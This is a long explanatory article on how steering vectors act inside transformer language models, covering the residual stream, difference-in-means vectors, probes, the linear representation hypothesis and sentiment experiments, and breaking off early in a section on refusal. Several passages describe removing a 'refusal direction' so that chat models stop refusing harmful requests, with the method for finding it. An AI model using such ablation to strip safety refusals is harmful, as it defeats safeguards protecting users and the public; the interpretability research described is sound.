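# How steering vectors act inside a transformer, and why one direction can control a behaviour

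## Transformers, steering vectors and the tools for studying them

A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that a researcher adds to a language model's internal state while it runs, to change what it writes. The model's weights and the prompt stay the same. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) had a model continue the words "I hate you because". Without steering, it produced "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen". After they added a vector built from the words "Love" and "Hate", it produced "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

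Researchers have since built vectors that make chat models flatter users more, refuse requests more often, or use more emoji. Moving the internal state in one direction often has an orderly effect, even though the state has hundreds or thousands of dimensions and still has to pass through many nonlinear layers after the addition. Explaining why requires knowing what the parts of the network do with their input.

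### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector of *d* numbers; *d* is 768 in the smallest GPT-2 and 1,600 in GPT-2-XL. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its output to it. The running sum for each token is called the residual stream. Its values, like other intermediate values in the network, are called activations.

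In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's embedding and everything that earlier layers have written. A vector added from outside therefore stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. Later layers may well do this, since Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components read a direction and write back its negative. They also point out that the stream has no preferred axes. Rotating the stream and adjusting the weight matrices to match would give the same model, so there is no reason to expect a concept to line up with a single coordinate.

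Each layer has an attention part and an MLP part (for "multi-layer perceptron"). If *h* is a token's residual stream vector on entering a layer, the vector on leaving it is

h_next = h + a + m, where a = Attn(N(h)) and m = MLP(N(h + a)).

N stands for normalization. The attention term also depends on the vectors of earlier tokens, although the shorthand doesn't show this. Attention is the only part of the layer that moves information between tokens.

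An attention layer consists of several heads working in parallel, and their outputs add up. Each head computes a query from the current token's vector and a key from the vector of every token so far. It takes the dot product of the query with each key, divides by the square root of the head's dimension, and applies a softmax, which turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one. These are the attention weights A(t, s), the share of attention that token *t* gives to token *s*. The literature calls this half of the head the QK circuit. The other half, the value path or OV circuit, determines what the head copies. Writing x(s) for the normalized vector of token *s*, the head adds to token *t*

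Σ A(t, s) · W_O W_V x(s), summed over all tokens s up to t,

where the matrix W_V extracts a value vector and W_O maps it back into the residual stream. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, compare the key to an index entry and the value to the information filed under it. An added vector can change which tokens a head reads from, or it can leave the attention weights alone and change what the head brings back. It can also do both.

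The MLP layer processes each token separately, and its standard form computes W_2 σ(W_1 x), where σ is a nonlinear function applied to each number in turn. Each neuron detects a pattern using one row of W_1 and, when it responds, adds its own column of W_2 to the stream. A layer typically has about four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Because σ is nonlinear, a neuron's response to a steering vector depends on what the token's vector already contains. With the common function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, a neuron well below its threshold stays at zero if the steering vector raises its input slightly, but switches on if the vector raises it enough.

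Normalization keeps the inputs to these parts at a steady size. The older method, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Llama 2 and many later models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Both then multiply the result by learned scaling factors. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) note in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that LayerNorm can be treated as a linear map plus a constant as long as the divisor stays fixed. Adding a large vector to the stream changes the divisor, which makes this treatment less accurate.

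After the last layer, the model normalizes the stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U. This gives one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

### Adding and removing a direction

Additive steering replaces the residual stream vector *h* at a chosen layer with

h' = h + αv,

where *v* is the steering vector and the number α is the steering strength. A negative α pushes the other way.

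The most common way to obtain *v* is difference-in-means, which takes the average activation at one layer over examples that show the behaviour and subtracts the average over contrasting examples that do not. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) used pairs of multiple-choice prompts that were identical up to the final answer letter, so that the subtraction would cancel whatever the two prompts shared.

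A residual stream with three dimensions is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose two examples with the behaviour give the activations (3, 2, 5) and (5, 0, 5), and two without it give (0, 1, 2) and (2, 1, 0). The averages are (4, 1, 5) and (1, 1, 1), so

v = (4, 1, 5) − (1, 1, 1) = (3, 0, 4).

The second coordinate varied between examples, but its average was the same with and without the behaviour, so it is zero in *v*. If the averages had differed, for instance because the examples with the behaviour were also longer, *v* would have included that difference.

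If a new token has h = (2, 1, 1), steering with α = 1 gives (5, 1, 5), and α = 2 gives (8, 1, 9). The next sublayer receives a normalized version of the steered vector. RMSNorm, without its learned factors, turns the original vector into about (1.41, 0.71, 0.71) and the one steered at α = 1 into about (1.21, 0.24, 1.21). The steering vector did not change the middle coordinate, but after normalization that coordinate is about a third of what it would be without steering.

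Directional ablation removes a direction instead of adding one. Divide *v* by its length, here 5, to get the unit vector u = (0.6, 0, 0.8). The component of *h* along *u* is the dot product h·u = 2, and ablation subtracts it:

h' = h − (h·u)u = (2, 1, 1) − 2 · (0.6, 0, 0.8) = (0.8, 1, −0.6).

The result has no component along *u*. Ferrando and colleagues cite the best-known use, in which removing a "refusal direction" from the output of every model component stops chat models from refusing harmful requests.

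Adding *v* raises every activation's component along *u* by the same amount. The token above goes from 2 to 7. A token at (5, 2, 5), which already looks like the examples with the behaviour, goes from 7 to 12, well beyond any of the four examples. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) objects that additive steering ignores how much of the behaviour is already present, so α alone does not determine how the model will behave. Ablation has a related weakness, because it sets every activation's component along *u* to zero, and zero need not be neutral. The two examples without the behaviour average 1.4 along *u*, so ablation overshoots them.

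### Where the vectors come from and where they go in

The term "steering vector" goes back to *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (2022), in which Subramani, Suresh and Peters used gradient descent to find, for a given sentence, a vector that made GPT-2 reproduce it almost perfectly. They could also often flip the sentiment of a restaurant review by adding the average vector for the opposite sentiment and subtracting the average for the original one. Turner and colleagues dropped the optimization and instead subtracted the activations of one prompt from those of another. In *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), Li and colleagues ranked individual attention heads by how well a classifier could read truthfulness from them, then shifted the top-ranked heads along "truthful" directions. Zou, Phan and colleagues named the wider field in *Representation Engineering*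 (2023) and applied it to honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. Panickssery and colleagues, whom many papers cite as Rimsky et al., averaged over hundreds of contrast pairs and steered Llama 2 Chat on seven behaviours, including sycophancy, hallucination and refusal. Their method, contrastive activation addition (CAA), is close to what most later work means by steering.

Most of these studies add the vector in the first half or the middle of the network. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer and found the largest effects around layer 13 of 32 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and at layer 14 or 15 of 40 in the 13-billion one. Subramani and colleagues recovered the target sentence perfectly at layers 6 and 7 of GPT-2's 12, scoring 100 on a measure of word overlap. The same procedure scored 34 at the embedding and under 7 just before the unembedding. The last score is unsurprising,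 because a constant vector added there raises and lowers the same logits at every step, which is a poor way to produce a sentence of different words. When the vector is added earlier, the remaining layers can make its effect differ from token to token.

The best depth for steering varies, though. When Turner and colleagues steered GPT-2-XL towards talk of weddings, the vector worked even at the first layer and was most effective at layer 6 of 48, where over 90% of completions were about weddings, compared with about 2% without steering.

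Methods differ more in which token positions they steer. Turner and colleagues add the vector to a subset of positions, usually aligned with the start of the prompt. CAA adds it to every position after the user's prompt. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) describes a variant that adds it at every position, including those in the prompt. The choice matters because attention at later positions uses the keys and values from earlier ones, so steering a prompt token can influence everything that follows, even if the later tokens aren't steered directly.

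How well *v* steers also depends on where the activations used to build it are read. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) kept the steering method fixed and varied only this source, across three models and four kinds of task. Vectors read at the last token of a prompt that asked for the behaviour, before the model had answered, succeeded 48% of the time on average. Success fell to 25% when the text also included an answer showing the behaviour and the vectors were read at the last token of that answer. Averaging over the answer text alone gave 20%. They conclude that the useful signal lies in what the model is about to do, and much less in what it has just done. Their figures use the best result from a search over layers and strengths, so they measure how well a vector can work after tuning. CAA reads its vectors at the answer letter, after the choice has been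 made, and still steers the model, so reading late makes steering less effective but doesn't prevent it.

### Tools for tracing the effect

A linear probe is the simplest way to test what information an activation contains. A researcher collects activations with labels, such as positive and negative sentiment, fits a linear classifier to them, and checks its accuracy on examples it has not seen. High accuracy means that a flat boundary in activation space separates the two groups, but not that the model uses this separation. The probe may also pick up a trivial difference between the groups. In the CAA data, for example, activations can always be separated by whether the answer letter was A or B, even at layers where the behaviour itself does not yet show. Researchers often train the same probe on random labels to see how much of its accuracy comes from the probe's own capacity to learn.

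Activation patching tests whether an activation causally affects a model's output. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from the other, and lets the rest of the network recompute. If the output changes, the patched activation matters for it, at least on those prompts. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, patching an MLP output changes the prediction from "Italy" to "France". One can also patch in an average over many prompts, a vector of zeros, or noise, but zeros and noise may put the network in a state that no ordinary text produces, which makes the result hard to interpret. Patching measures the total effect of a change on everything downstream, so one cannot tell from the output alone which downstream response mattered.

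For steering, a more targeted experiment is to freeze a component at its unsteered value. Researchers first run the model without the vector and store, for example, all the attention weights. They then run it on the same tokens with the vector added, but replace the new attention weights with the stored ones. If the steered behaviour disappears, it depended on the vector changing where the heads read from, and if it survives, it did not. Path patching, which Ferrando and colleagues describe, generalises this method and separates a component's direct effect on the output from its indirect effect through other components.

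Frozen runs need careful interpretation because they put the network in a mixed state that neither ordinary run would produce. Other components may also compensate for the missing response, which is called self-repair. The losses from freezing two components separately do not necessarily add up to the loss from freezing both.

The logit lens skips all later layers by multiplying an intermediate vector directly by W_U, then lists the tokens with the highest scores. Applied to a steering vector *v*, it shows which tokens *v* would promote if later layers left it unchanged. If a wedding vector promotes "bride", that is some evidence that it represents the intended concept. A vector that promotes nothing recognizable may still steer well, because later layers can convert it into something else. On some models the lens gives implausible results even for ordinary activations, so researchers have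 trained small translation maps for each layer.

The layer equation ties these tools together. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, unroll it into a sum of the embedding and every later contribution. Do the same for two runs on the same tokens, one with αv added after layer ℓ and one without, and subtract. At a steered token the two residual streams differ, after the last layer, by exactly

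αv + Σ (Δa + Δm), summed over the layers after ℓ,

where Δa and Δm are the changes in what attention and the MLP write. The first term is the vector itself, arriving unchanged. All the rest is the network's reaction to it, including the reaction to steered tokens earlier in the text.

One question is how much of the new behaviour comes from αv directly, how much from attention heads attending to different tokens or carrying different values, and how much from the MLP layers. A harder question is why one direction is enough to control the behaviour. Under the linear representation hypothesis, models represent many concepts as directions in activation space, so steering would increase a quantity the model already represents. But adding the vector could also move the network from one stable state to another, or be one of many inputs that trigger the same later computation. A successful steering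 experiment alone does not show which of these explanations is correct.

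## The linear representation hypothesis and what probes show

The most common explanation of steering is the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 447 new papers that use the term in 2025, up from 11 in 2023. Much of the surveyed work assumes the hypothesis to justify probing or steering, without testing it.

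### Weak and strong versions

The linear representation hypothesis is that models represent features, at least approximately, as directions in activation space. The weak version applies to some features, and the strong version to all or nearly all. A feature is any property of the text that someone tries to read from the activations or change by editing them, such as the language the text is written in or whether a statement is true.

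The strong version of the hypothesis has counterexamples. For instance, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is hard to refute, because finding one concept without a direction doesn't show that others lack one, and results for one model may not hold for another. Lee and colleagues therefore argue that a claim of linearity is testable only if it specifies the model, the layer, the dataset and the exact definition of the feature.

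Whether a linear probe can read a feature accurately can depend on how the feature is defined. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment by Nanda and co-workers (2023) on a small transformer trained on moves from the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a stone was black or white were only 62–75% accurate. Probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99% accuracy in the middle of the network. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one description of the board into the other, but only the description in terms of "mine" and "yours" is linear in the activations.

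Steering a particular behaviour only requires linearity to hold for the concept one wants to change, at the layer where one adds the vector, which is much less than the strong version of the hypothesis claims. *From Weights to Activations* (2026), which treats steering as a way of adapting models without retraining them, notes that its argument does not depend on linearity holding for every concept, layer or model.

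### Reading a concept and changing it

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that people use "linear representation" for three different claims:

- **Subspace:** changing a concept always moves the vector in the same direction, so that "queen" minus "king" is parallel to "woman" minus "man".
- **Measurement:** a linear probe can read the concept.
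- **Intervention:** adding a suitable vector changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone.

Probing experiments support the measurement claim, while steering relies on the intervention claim. Park and colleagues show how the two claims are connected at the end of the network, where the model turns its final vector into probabilities.

Let λ be the final vector for some context, and let γ(y) be the column of the unembedding matrix that belongs to token y. The logit of y is the dot product λ·γ(y). A concept W, such as male→female, comes with pairs of words that differ only in that concept. Suppose the subspace claim holds for these words, so that γ("queen") − γ("king") = aγ_W, where the direction γ_W is the same for all pairs and the positive number a may vary. The softmax then gives

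log [P("queen") / P("king")] = λ·(γ("queen") − γ("king")) = a(λ·γ_W).

The right-hand side is a linear function of λ, so γ_W is a linear probe for gender. If the context suggests a monarch, λ·γ_W determines how probable "queen" is relative to "king".

Now add a steering vector cλ_W to λ. The log-odds of "queen" over "king" change by ca(λ_W·γ_W). But the same addition can affect another concept Z, such as capitalization, because the log-odds of "King" over "king" change in proportion to λ_W·γ_Z. A vector that changes gender and nothing else must therefore satisfy

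λ_W·γ_W > 0 and λ_W·γ_Z = 0

for every concept Z that can vary independently of W. Park and colleagues call such concepts causally separable. Gender and language are causally separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. English→French and English→Russian are not, because a word cannot move along both at once.

Steering with the probe direction for one concept may also change the score for another. Suppose the probe directions for concepts W and Z are γ_W = (1, 0) and γ_Z = (0.8, 0.6). Steering with γ_W raises the score for W by 1 and the score for Z by 0.8. Steering with (0.6, −0.8) instead raises the score for W by 0.6 and leaves the score for Z unchanged.

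The causal inner product turns the probe into the steering vector. An inner product is a rule for multiplying two vectors to get a number, and it determines which vectors count as orthogonal. Park and colleagues replace the ordinary dot product u·w with u·(Mw), where they choose the matrix M so that causally separable concepts become orthogonal:

γ_Z·(Mγ_W) = 0.

This is the condition the steering vector had to satisfy, with Mγ_W in place of λ_W, so λ_W = Mγ_W. In the example, M has rows (1, −1.33) and (−1.33, 4.56). Multiplying it by (1, 0) gives (1, −1.33), which is parallel to (0.6, −0.8).

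To estimate M for a real model, Park and colleagues assume that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the values of causally separable concepts are independent. Under this assumption, the inverse covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors is a valid choice for M, though not the only one. With this choice, the steering vector is λ_W = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W.

The ordinary dot product isn't good enough for measuring angles between concepts, because training constrains only the probabilities. Multiplying every unembedding vector by an invertible matrix A, and every context vector by the inverse transpose of A, leaves all logits the same but can change those angles. Parallel vectors remain parallel, however. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language model theory, describes a related theorem that, under certain conditions, linear properties hold either in all models that produce the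 same probabilities or in none. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same.

Park and colleagues tested their framework on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with 27 concepts. For 26 of them, the concept's word pairs lined up with a common direction much better than random pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part. The direction from French words to Spanish words also worked as a probe, separating French from Spanish Wikipedia passages, while the male→female direction did not. In a steering test, "king" was originally the most likely next word after "Long live the". As they added more of the male→female vector, "queen" took first place and "king" dropped out of the top five.

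These results don't fully explain ordinary steering, because the theory covers only the final vector. Part of the linearity there comes from the architecture, since the log-odds between any two tokens are always linear in that vector. Park and colleagues also found that many word pairs share a direction, which the architecture doesn't guarantee. Neither fact necessarily holds in the middle layers, where most studies add their vectors and where, according to Lee and colleagues, the linear signal for sentiment is strongest.

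The framework also relies on pairs of single tokens. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, object that no single token makes "The earth is flat" untruthful, and that "king" and "queen" differ in first letter and playing-card rank as well as gender. Instead, they take the differences between activations on contrasting prompts, scale them to the same length and add them up. If the scaled differences scatter evenly around the true direction, this sum is the most likely estimate of it. The procedure is close to difference-in-means and gives that method some theoretical support.

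Orthogonality between concept directions is weaker evidence than it looks, because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal anyway. In the 1,600 dimensions of GPT-2-XL, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/√1600 = 0.025. Park and colleagues found that most of their 27 concepts were nearly orthogonal under the causal inner product. Park's follow-up, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the approach to more than 900 concepts, including ones without a natural opposite, such as "is an animal". *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the orthogonality in both papers appears practically everywhere, even where it shouldn't. The steering tests do not depend on orthogonality, since they measure the effect on the output.

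### Why training might produce directions

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) traces the shared directions to next-token prediction. In its mathematical model, a text reflects a set of yes-or-no concepts. For example, the context "The ruler of a kingdom is a" shows that the next word concerns royalty but leaves its gender open until the word "king" or "queen" settles it.

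Suppose the model has learned that, in any context that leaves gender open, the odds of female to male are the same whatever else the word is about. For a context vector λ, the log-odds are λ·(γ("queen") − γ("king")) for one pair and λ·(γ("woman") − γ("man")) for another. If these are equal for every such λ, the two differences between word vectors are the same, except possibly in directions orthogonal to every such λ. But equal odds are a strong assumption, since real text has more kings than queens and more female nurses than male ones.

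The other argument from Jiang and colleagues does not need this assumption. It considers contexts that determine the gender, after which words of the wrong gender should have zero probability. A softmax output can approach zero only if the difference between the logits grows without limit, so training keeps pushing the word vectors apart. For a simplified version of this training problem with fixed context vectors, they prove that gradient descent moves the vector differences for all word pairs towards one direction, which separates male contexts from female contexts by the widest margin. Because this direction depends on the contexts and not on the word pair, "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man" end up parallel.

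If the context vectors also change during training, and start out orthogonal and equally long, the difference between contexts converges to the same direction as the difference between words. Reading and steering would then use the same vector. In simulations with three to seven randomly related concepts, all of these differences had average cosines above 0.97. In Llama 2, the average difference between French and Spanish versions of the same passage was closer to the French→Spanish word direction than to the directions for unrelated concepts, but its cosine with the word direction was lower than in the simulations.

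This account concerns the last layer, but a simpler argument applies to the middle layers. Attention heads and MLP layers both begin by taking dot products with the token's vector, so the next component can read a concept stored along a direction in a single step. It would need extra computation to read a concept stored in a more complicated way.

A residual stream with *d* dimensions has room for only *d* exactly orthogonal directions, but a model has to deal with far more concepts than that. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that small artificial networks can store more features than they have dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly, which they call superposition. They also showed that these networks can compute with features stored this way.

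Three features in a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart, illustrate superposition. When one feature is active at strength 1, the dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU sets the negative values to zero, leaving only the active feature. When two features are active, both at strength 1, the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features appear at half their true strength. Superposition works well as long as few of the overlapping features are active at the same time.

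Rare features may not have a direction. In the toy networks of *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), frequent features tended to have longer vectors, and most features were either fully represented or barely represented. Lee and colleagues report a similar pattern in language models. GPT-J and OLMo 7B linearly represent the frequent relation between a country and its capital, but Merullo and colleagues found no linear representation of the rarer relation between a company and its CEO.

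Superposition also means that steering has side effects. If two feature directions have a cosine similarity of 0.1, adding a vector of length 10 along one shifts the readout of the other by 1.

### Why a direction that detects a concept need not control it

When features overlap, the best direction for reading a concept differs from the direction along which the concept varies. Suppose that activations have two coordinates, and that examples with the concept differ from examples without it by δ = (1, 0) on average. Within each group, both coordinates have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The inverse of this covariance matrix Σ has the rows (2.78, −2.22) and (−2.22, 2.78). For normally distributed data, the optimal linear probe is

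Σ⁻¹δ = (2.78, −2.22).

The second coordinate has the same average with and without the concept, yet the probe gives it almost as much weight as the first because the two are correlated. When the second coordinate is high, the first is probably high too, for reasons unrelated to the concept, and the probe subtracts this expected part from the first coordinate. With two groups of equal size, accuracy rises from about 69% for the mean difference to about 80% for the optimal probe.

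The correction that makes the probe more accurate makes a steering vector worse. Scaled to length 1, the probe direction is (0.78, −0.62). If later layers read the concept from the first coordinate alone, this vector has less effect than the mean difference, (1, 0), and it also lowers the second coordinate, which other computations may use. If later layers read the concept as the first coordinate plus twice the second, the mean difference raises their reading by 1, while the probe direction lowers it by 0.47, so steering with the probe direction would produce the opposite of the intended behaviour.

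Nora Belrose, in a post for the research group EleutherAI, explains why the mean difference δ is the safer choice. Suppose the model reads the concept from an activation h with some unknown linear function, β·h plus a constant, that predicts the concept's labels better than a constant guess would. The function's average output must then be higher for examples with the concept than for those without it. The gap between those averages is β·δ, so β·δ > 0, and adding δ to the activation always increases the function's output. A steering vector with a component orthogonal to δ has no such guarantee, because β could have a large component pointing against that component. Among vectors of a given length, one in the direction of δ therefore has the best worst-case effect.

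The mean difference is not always the best steering direction. If the model read the concept with the optimal probe from the example, steering along that probe would change the model's reading by 3.56 per unit of length, compared with 2.78 for the mean difference. The argument for the mean difference also assumes that the model reads the concept linearly, so it cannot be evidence for the linear representation hypothesis.

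Marks and Tegmark (2023) tested both kinds of direction on Llama 2 in *The Geometry of Truth*. They built datasets of simple statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and used activation patching to find where the model carries information about whether a statement is true. In the 13-billion-parameter model, this information is in the activations at the last word of the statement and the punctuation that follows it.

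They then trained probes on one dataset and used the resulting directions to steer the model on another. The prompt asked the model to label statements such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'" as true or false. They scaled each vector so that adding it would shift the model's representation of the average false statement to that of the average true one, as measured by the vector's own probe. They measured how far the model's answers moved on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model called false statements true as confidently as it did true ones.

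In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction that logistic regression found from statements about cities had a steering score of 0.13, while the mean difference from the same statements scored 0.77. When the training data also included negated statements, the scores were 0.33 and 0.85. The probes had very similar accuracy on the Spanish statements, so accuracy would not have predicted which direction steered well. The mean difference had a smaller advantage in the 70-billion-parameter model, where the two city directions scored 0.55 and 0.58 for turning false into true, and logistic regression did better at turning true into false. Nguyen and Leng note that probe weights also steered truthfulness much worse than activation differences did in *Inference-Time Intervention*.

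Marks and Tegmark also computed a mean difference between likely and unlikely continuations of text that made no factual claims. As a probe for truth, this direction did worse than chance on some datasets, yet it scored 0.70 for making the 13-billion-parameter model treat false statements as true. True Spanish statements also tend to be probable, which may explain part of the effect, but Marks and Tegmark leave it as an open question. A vector that changes whether a model treats statements as true therefore need not represent truth. Even for their better directions, the results cannot distinguish truth from common belief, because the statements were all simple and uncontroversial.

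Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compared detection and steering on a much larger scale, with 500 concepts and two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a passage with the concept gets a higher score than one without it, where 0.5 is chance. For steering, another language model gave each output three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, which is low if any of them is low.

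| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen by label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The linear probe and the mean difference detect concepts equally well, but the mean difference steers more than twice as well. The sparse autoencoder rows also show better detection without better steering. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks activations down into a large set of directions, few of which are active at a time. Picking the direction that best detected the concept, instead of the one whose label matched it, raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse.

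ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced in the same paper, improves on the mean difference by training one direction both to detect the concept and to make responses containing it more likely when added to the model's activations. Its detection score is no better than the probe's, but its steering score is more than five times as high. Training a single direction for its effect on the output can therefore make it steer much better than the probe or the mean difference.

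The mean difference may have scored low partly because of how Wu and colleagues built their data. GPT-4o-mini wrote the examples with the concept, while the model to be steered wrote the examples without it. The examples with the concept also came from one genre, such as code or mathematics, and the others came from all genres. The mean difference would include these contrasts along with the concept. High detection scores are less impressive than they seem, because a classifier that only counted words, without using the model's activations, reached 0.914.

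### Local and global linearity

A steering effect that grows in proportion to the steering strength may look like evidence for the hypothesis, but for small strengths almost any network would show it. Let F(h) be some measure of the behaviour, such as the log-odds of refusing, as a function of the activation *h*. If F is smooth, then for small α

F(h + αv) ≈ F(h) + αJ(h)v,

where J(h) is the Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives of F at *h*. Every smooth function looks linear if one zooms in far enough. This is local linearity, and it leaves open whether J(h)v is positive for one token and negative for the next.

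The hypothesis requires global linearity, meaning that the same direction must raise F for many different tokens and over distances as large as the gap between examples with and without the behaviour. The function F(h) = h₁h₂ is smooth but fails this requirement. At the point (1, 1), its Jacobian is (1, 1), so moving in that direction raises F. At (−1, −1), the Jacobian is (−1, −1), so the same move lowers F. No fixed vector works at both points, although each point has a vector that works there. A linear probe also cannot separate positive from negative values of F.

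The Othello result has the same structure. Ownership can be written as +1 for the moving player's stones and −1 for the opponent's, and the turn as +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. Their product is +1 for a black stone and −1 for a white one. A vector that turned "yours" into "mine" would push a stone towards black on black's turns and towards white on white's. It would always steer ownership correctly, but it would steer colour correctly only half the time.

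Testing for global linearity means checking whether a direction found on one kind of text works on others. Marks and Tegmark's city vectors pass such a test, since they changed the model's answers about Spanish words. But in the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction that separated true from false statements of the form "x is larger than y" pointed the opposite way from the direction for "x is smaller than y". In the 70-billion-parameter model, the two datasets shared a direction. Marks and Tegmark take this as a sign that larger models represent more abstract concepts linearly. In the smaller model, a probe could be highly accurate on one of these datasets and still give a vector that steers the model the wrong way on the other.

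In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) studied 36 behaviours in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat. For each contrasting pair of examples in a behaviour's dataset, he computed the cosine between that pair's activation difference and the average difference used for steering. Steering was more reliable for behaviours whose activation differences pointed in similar directions, and for those whose examples with and without the behaviour were well separated along the steering vector. Braun concludes that steering becomes unreliable when a straight line is a poor approximation of how the model represents the behaviour.

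## Experiments in which one direction controls a behaviour

Since probing alone cannot show whether a model uses a direction, researchers change the activation along that direction and see how the output responds.

### Sufficiency and necessity

Researchers add a direction to test whether it is sufficient for a behaviour, and remove it to test whether it is necessary. Adding a sufficient direction makes the model show the behaviour on prompts that normally don't produce it, and removing a necessary one stops the behaviour on prompts that normally do.

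A direction can be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary, or the reverse. Suppose a model refuses a request when at least one of two internal scores, a and b, is above 1. If both are 0, raising a to 2 causes a refusal, so a is sufficient. But if both are 2, setting a to 0 changes nothing, so a isn't necessary. If the model instead refuses only when both scores are above 1, setting a to 0 prevents every refusal, but raising a doesn't cause one when b is 0, so a is necessary but not sufficient.

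Adding a long enough vector will disrupt almost any computation. Careful researchers therefore compare the effect of the chosen direction with that of a random one of the same length, and check that the model still writes fluent text.

Directional patching, which applies activation patching to a single direction, is a gentler test than adding a vector. It replaces the component of prompt B's activation along a unit vector u with the component from prompt A:

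h_B' = h_B + (h_A·u − h_B·u)u.

The new component is one that ordinary text produces, whereas adding αv can push the component to values that never normally occur.

### Sentiment

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) used all three interventions on GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. They wrote short film reviews from a template, each with either two positive words (such as "incredible" and "enjoyed") or two negative ones, and had the models complete the sentence "This movie is".

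They looked for a sentiment direction in five ways. Two were the mean difference and logistic regression. Two others, k-means clustering and principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction of greatest variation, need no labels. The fifth, distributed alignment search (DAS), uses gradient descent to find the direction that changes the output most when patched. In the first layer of the smallest GPT-2 model, the cosines between the five directions ranged from 0.73 to 0.99. The mean difference and logistic regression gave almost the same direction, whereas the truth directions that Marks and Tegmark compared agreed less closely.

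Tigges and colleagues then patched each direction between positive and negative reviews in the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia and counted how often the predicted sentiment flipped. They repeated the test on phrases from real film reviews, which they had not used to find the directions.

| Direction | Template reviews flipped | Real reviews flipped |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 100% | 53.5% |
| Logistic regression | 86.4% | 16.8% |
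| Mean difference | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| K-means | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| PCA | 72.7% | 12.3% |
| Random | 0.0% | 0.6% |

All five directions transferred to real reviews to some extent, but the four simpler ones flipped only about one in eight to one in six predictions. Giving DAS more dimensions didn't help. It flipped the prediction on 49% of the real reviews with two dimensions and 39% with three.

Tigges and colleagues also used the direction to steer the model's writing. They started from an enthusiastic review and added increasingly negative multiples of the vector at the first layer, and the continuations became steadily more negative while staying mostly coherent. The direction also tracks more than the sentiment of single words. In phrases such as "don't doubt it", the negated word usually moved from the negative side of the direction to the positive side by the tenth layer.

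The necessity test used real reviews that the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia classified correctly. Removing the DAS direction at every token and layer reduced accuracy from 100% to 62%, where guessing would give 50%. Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. The DAS direction therefore accounts for about three quarters of the model's accuracy above chance on these reviews.

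Tigges and colleagues suspect that their direction could split into more specific kinds of sentiment. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) follows up by describing the same event in positive and negative terms while varying how the text uses the sentiment. It argues that a single shared direction may not capture everything the model represents about sentiment.

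### Refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference between the mean activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at the tokens that the chat format inserts between the instruction and the reply. This gave one candidate vector for each layer and token position, and they kept the one that best controlled refusal on separate prompts while changing little else.

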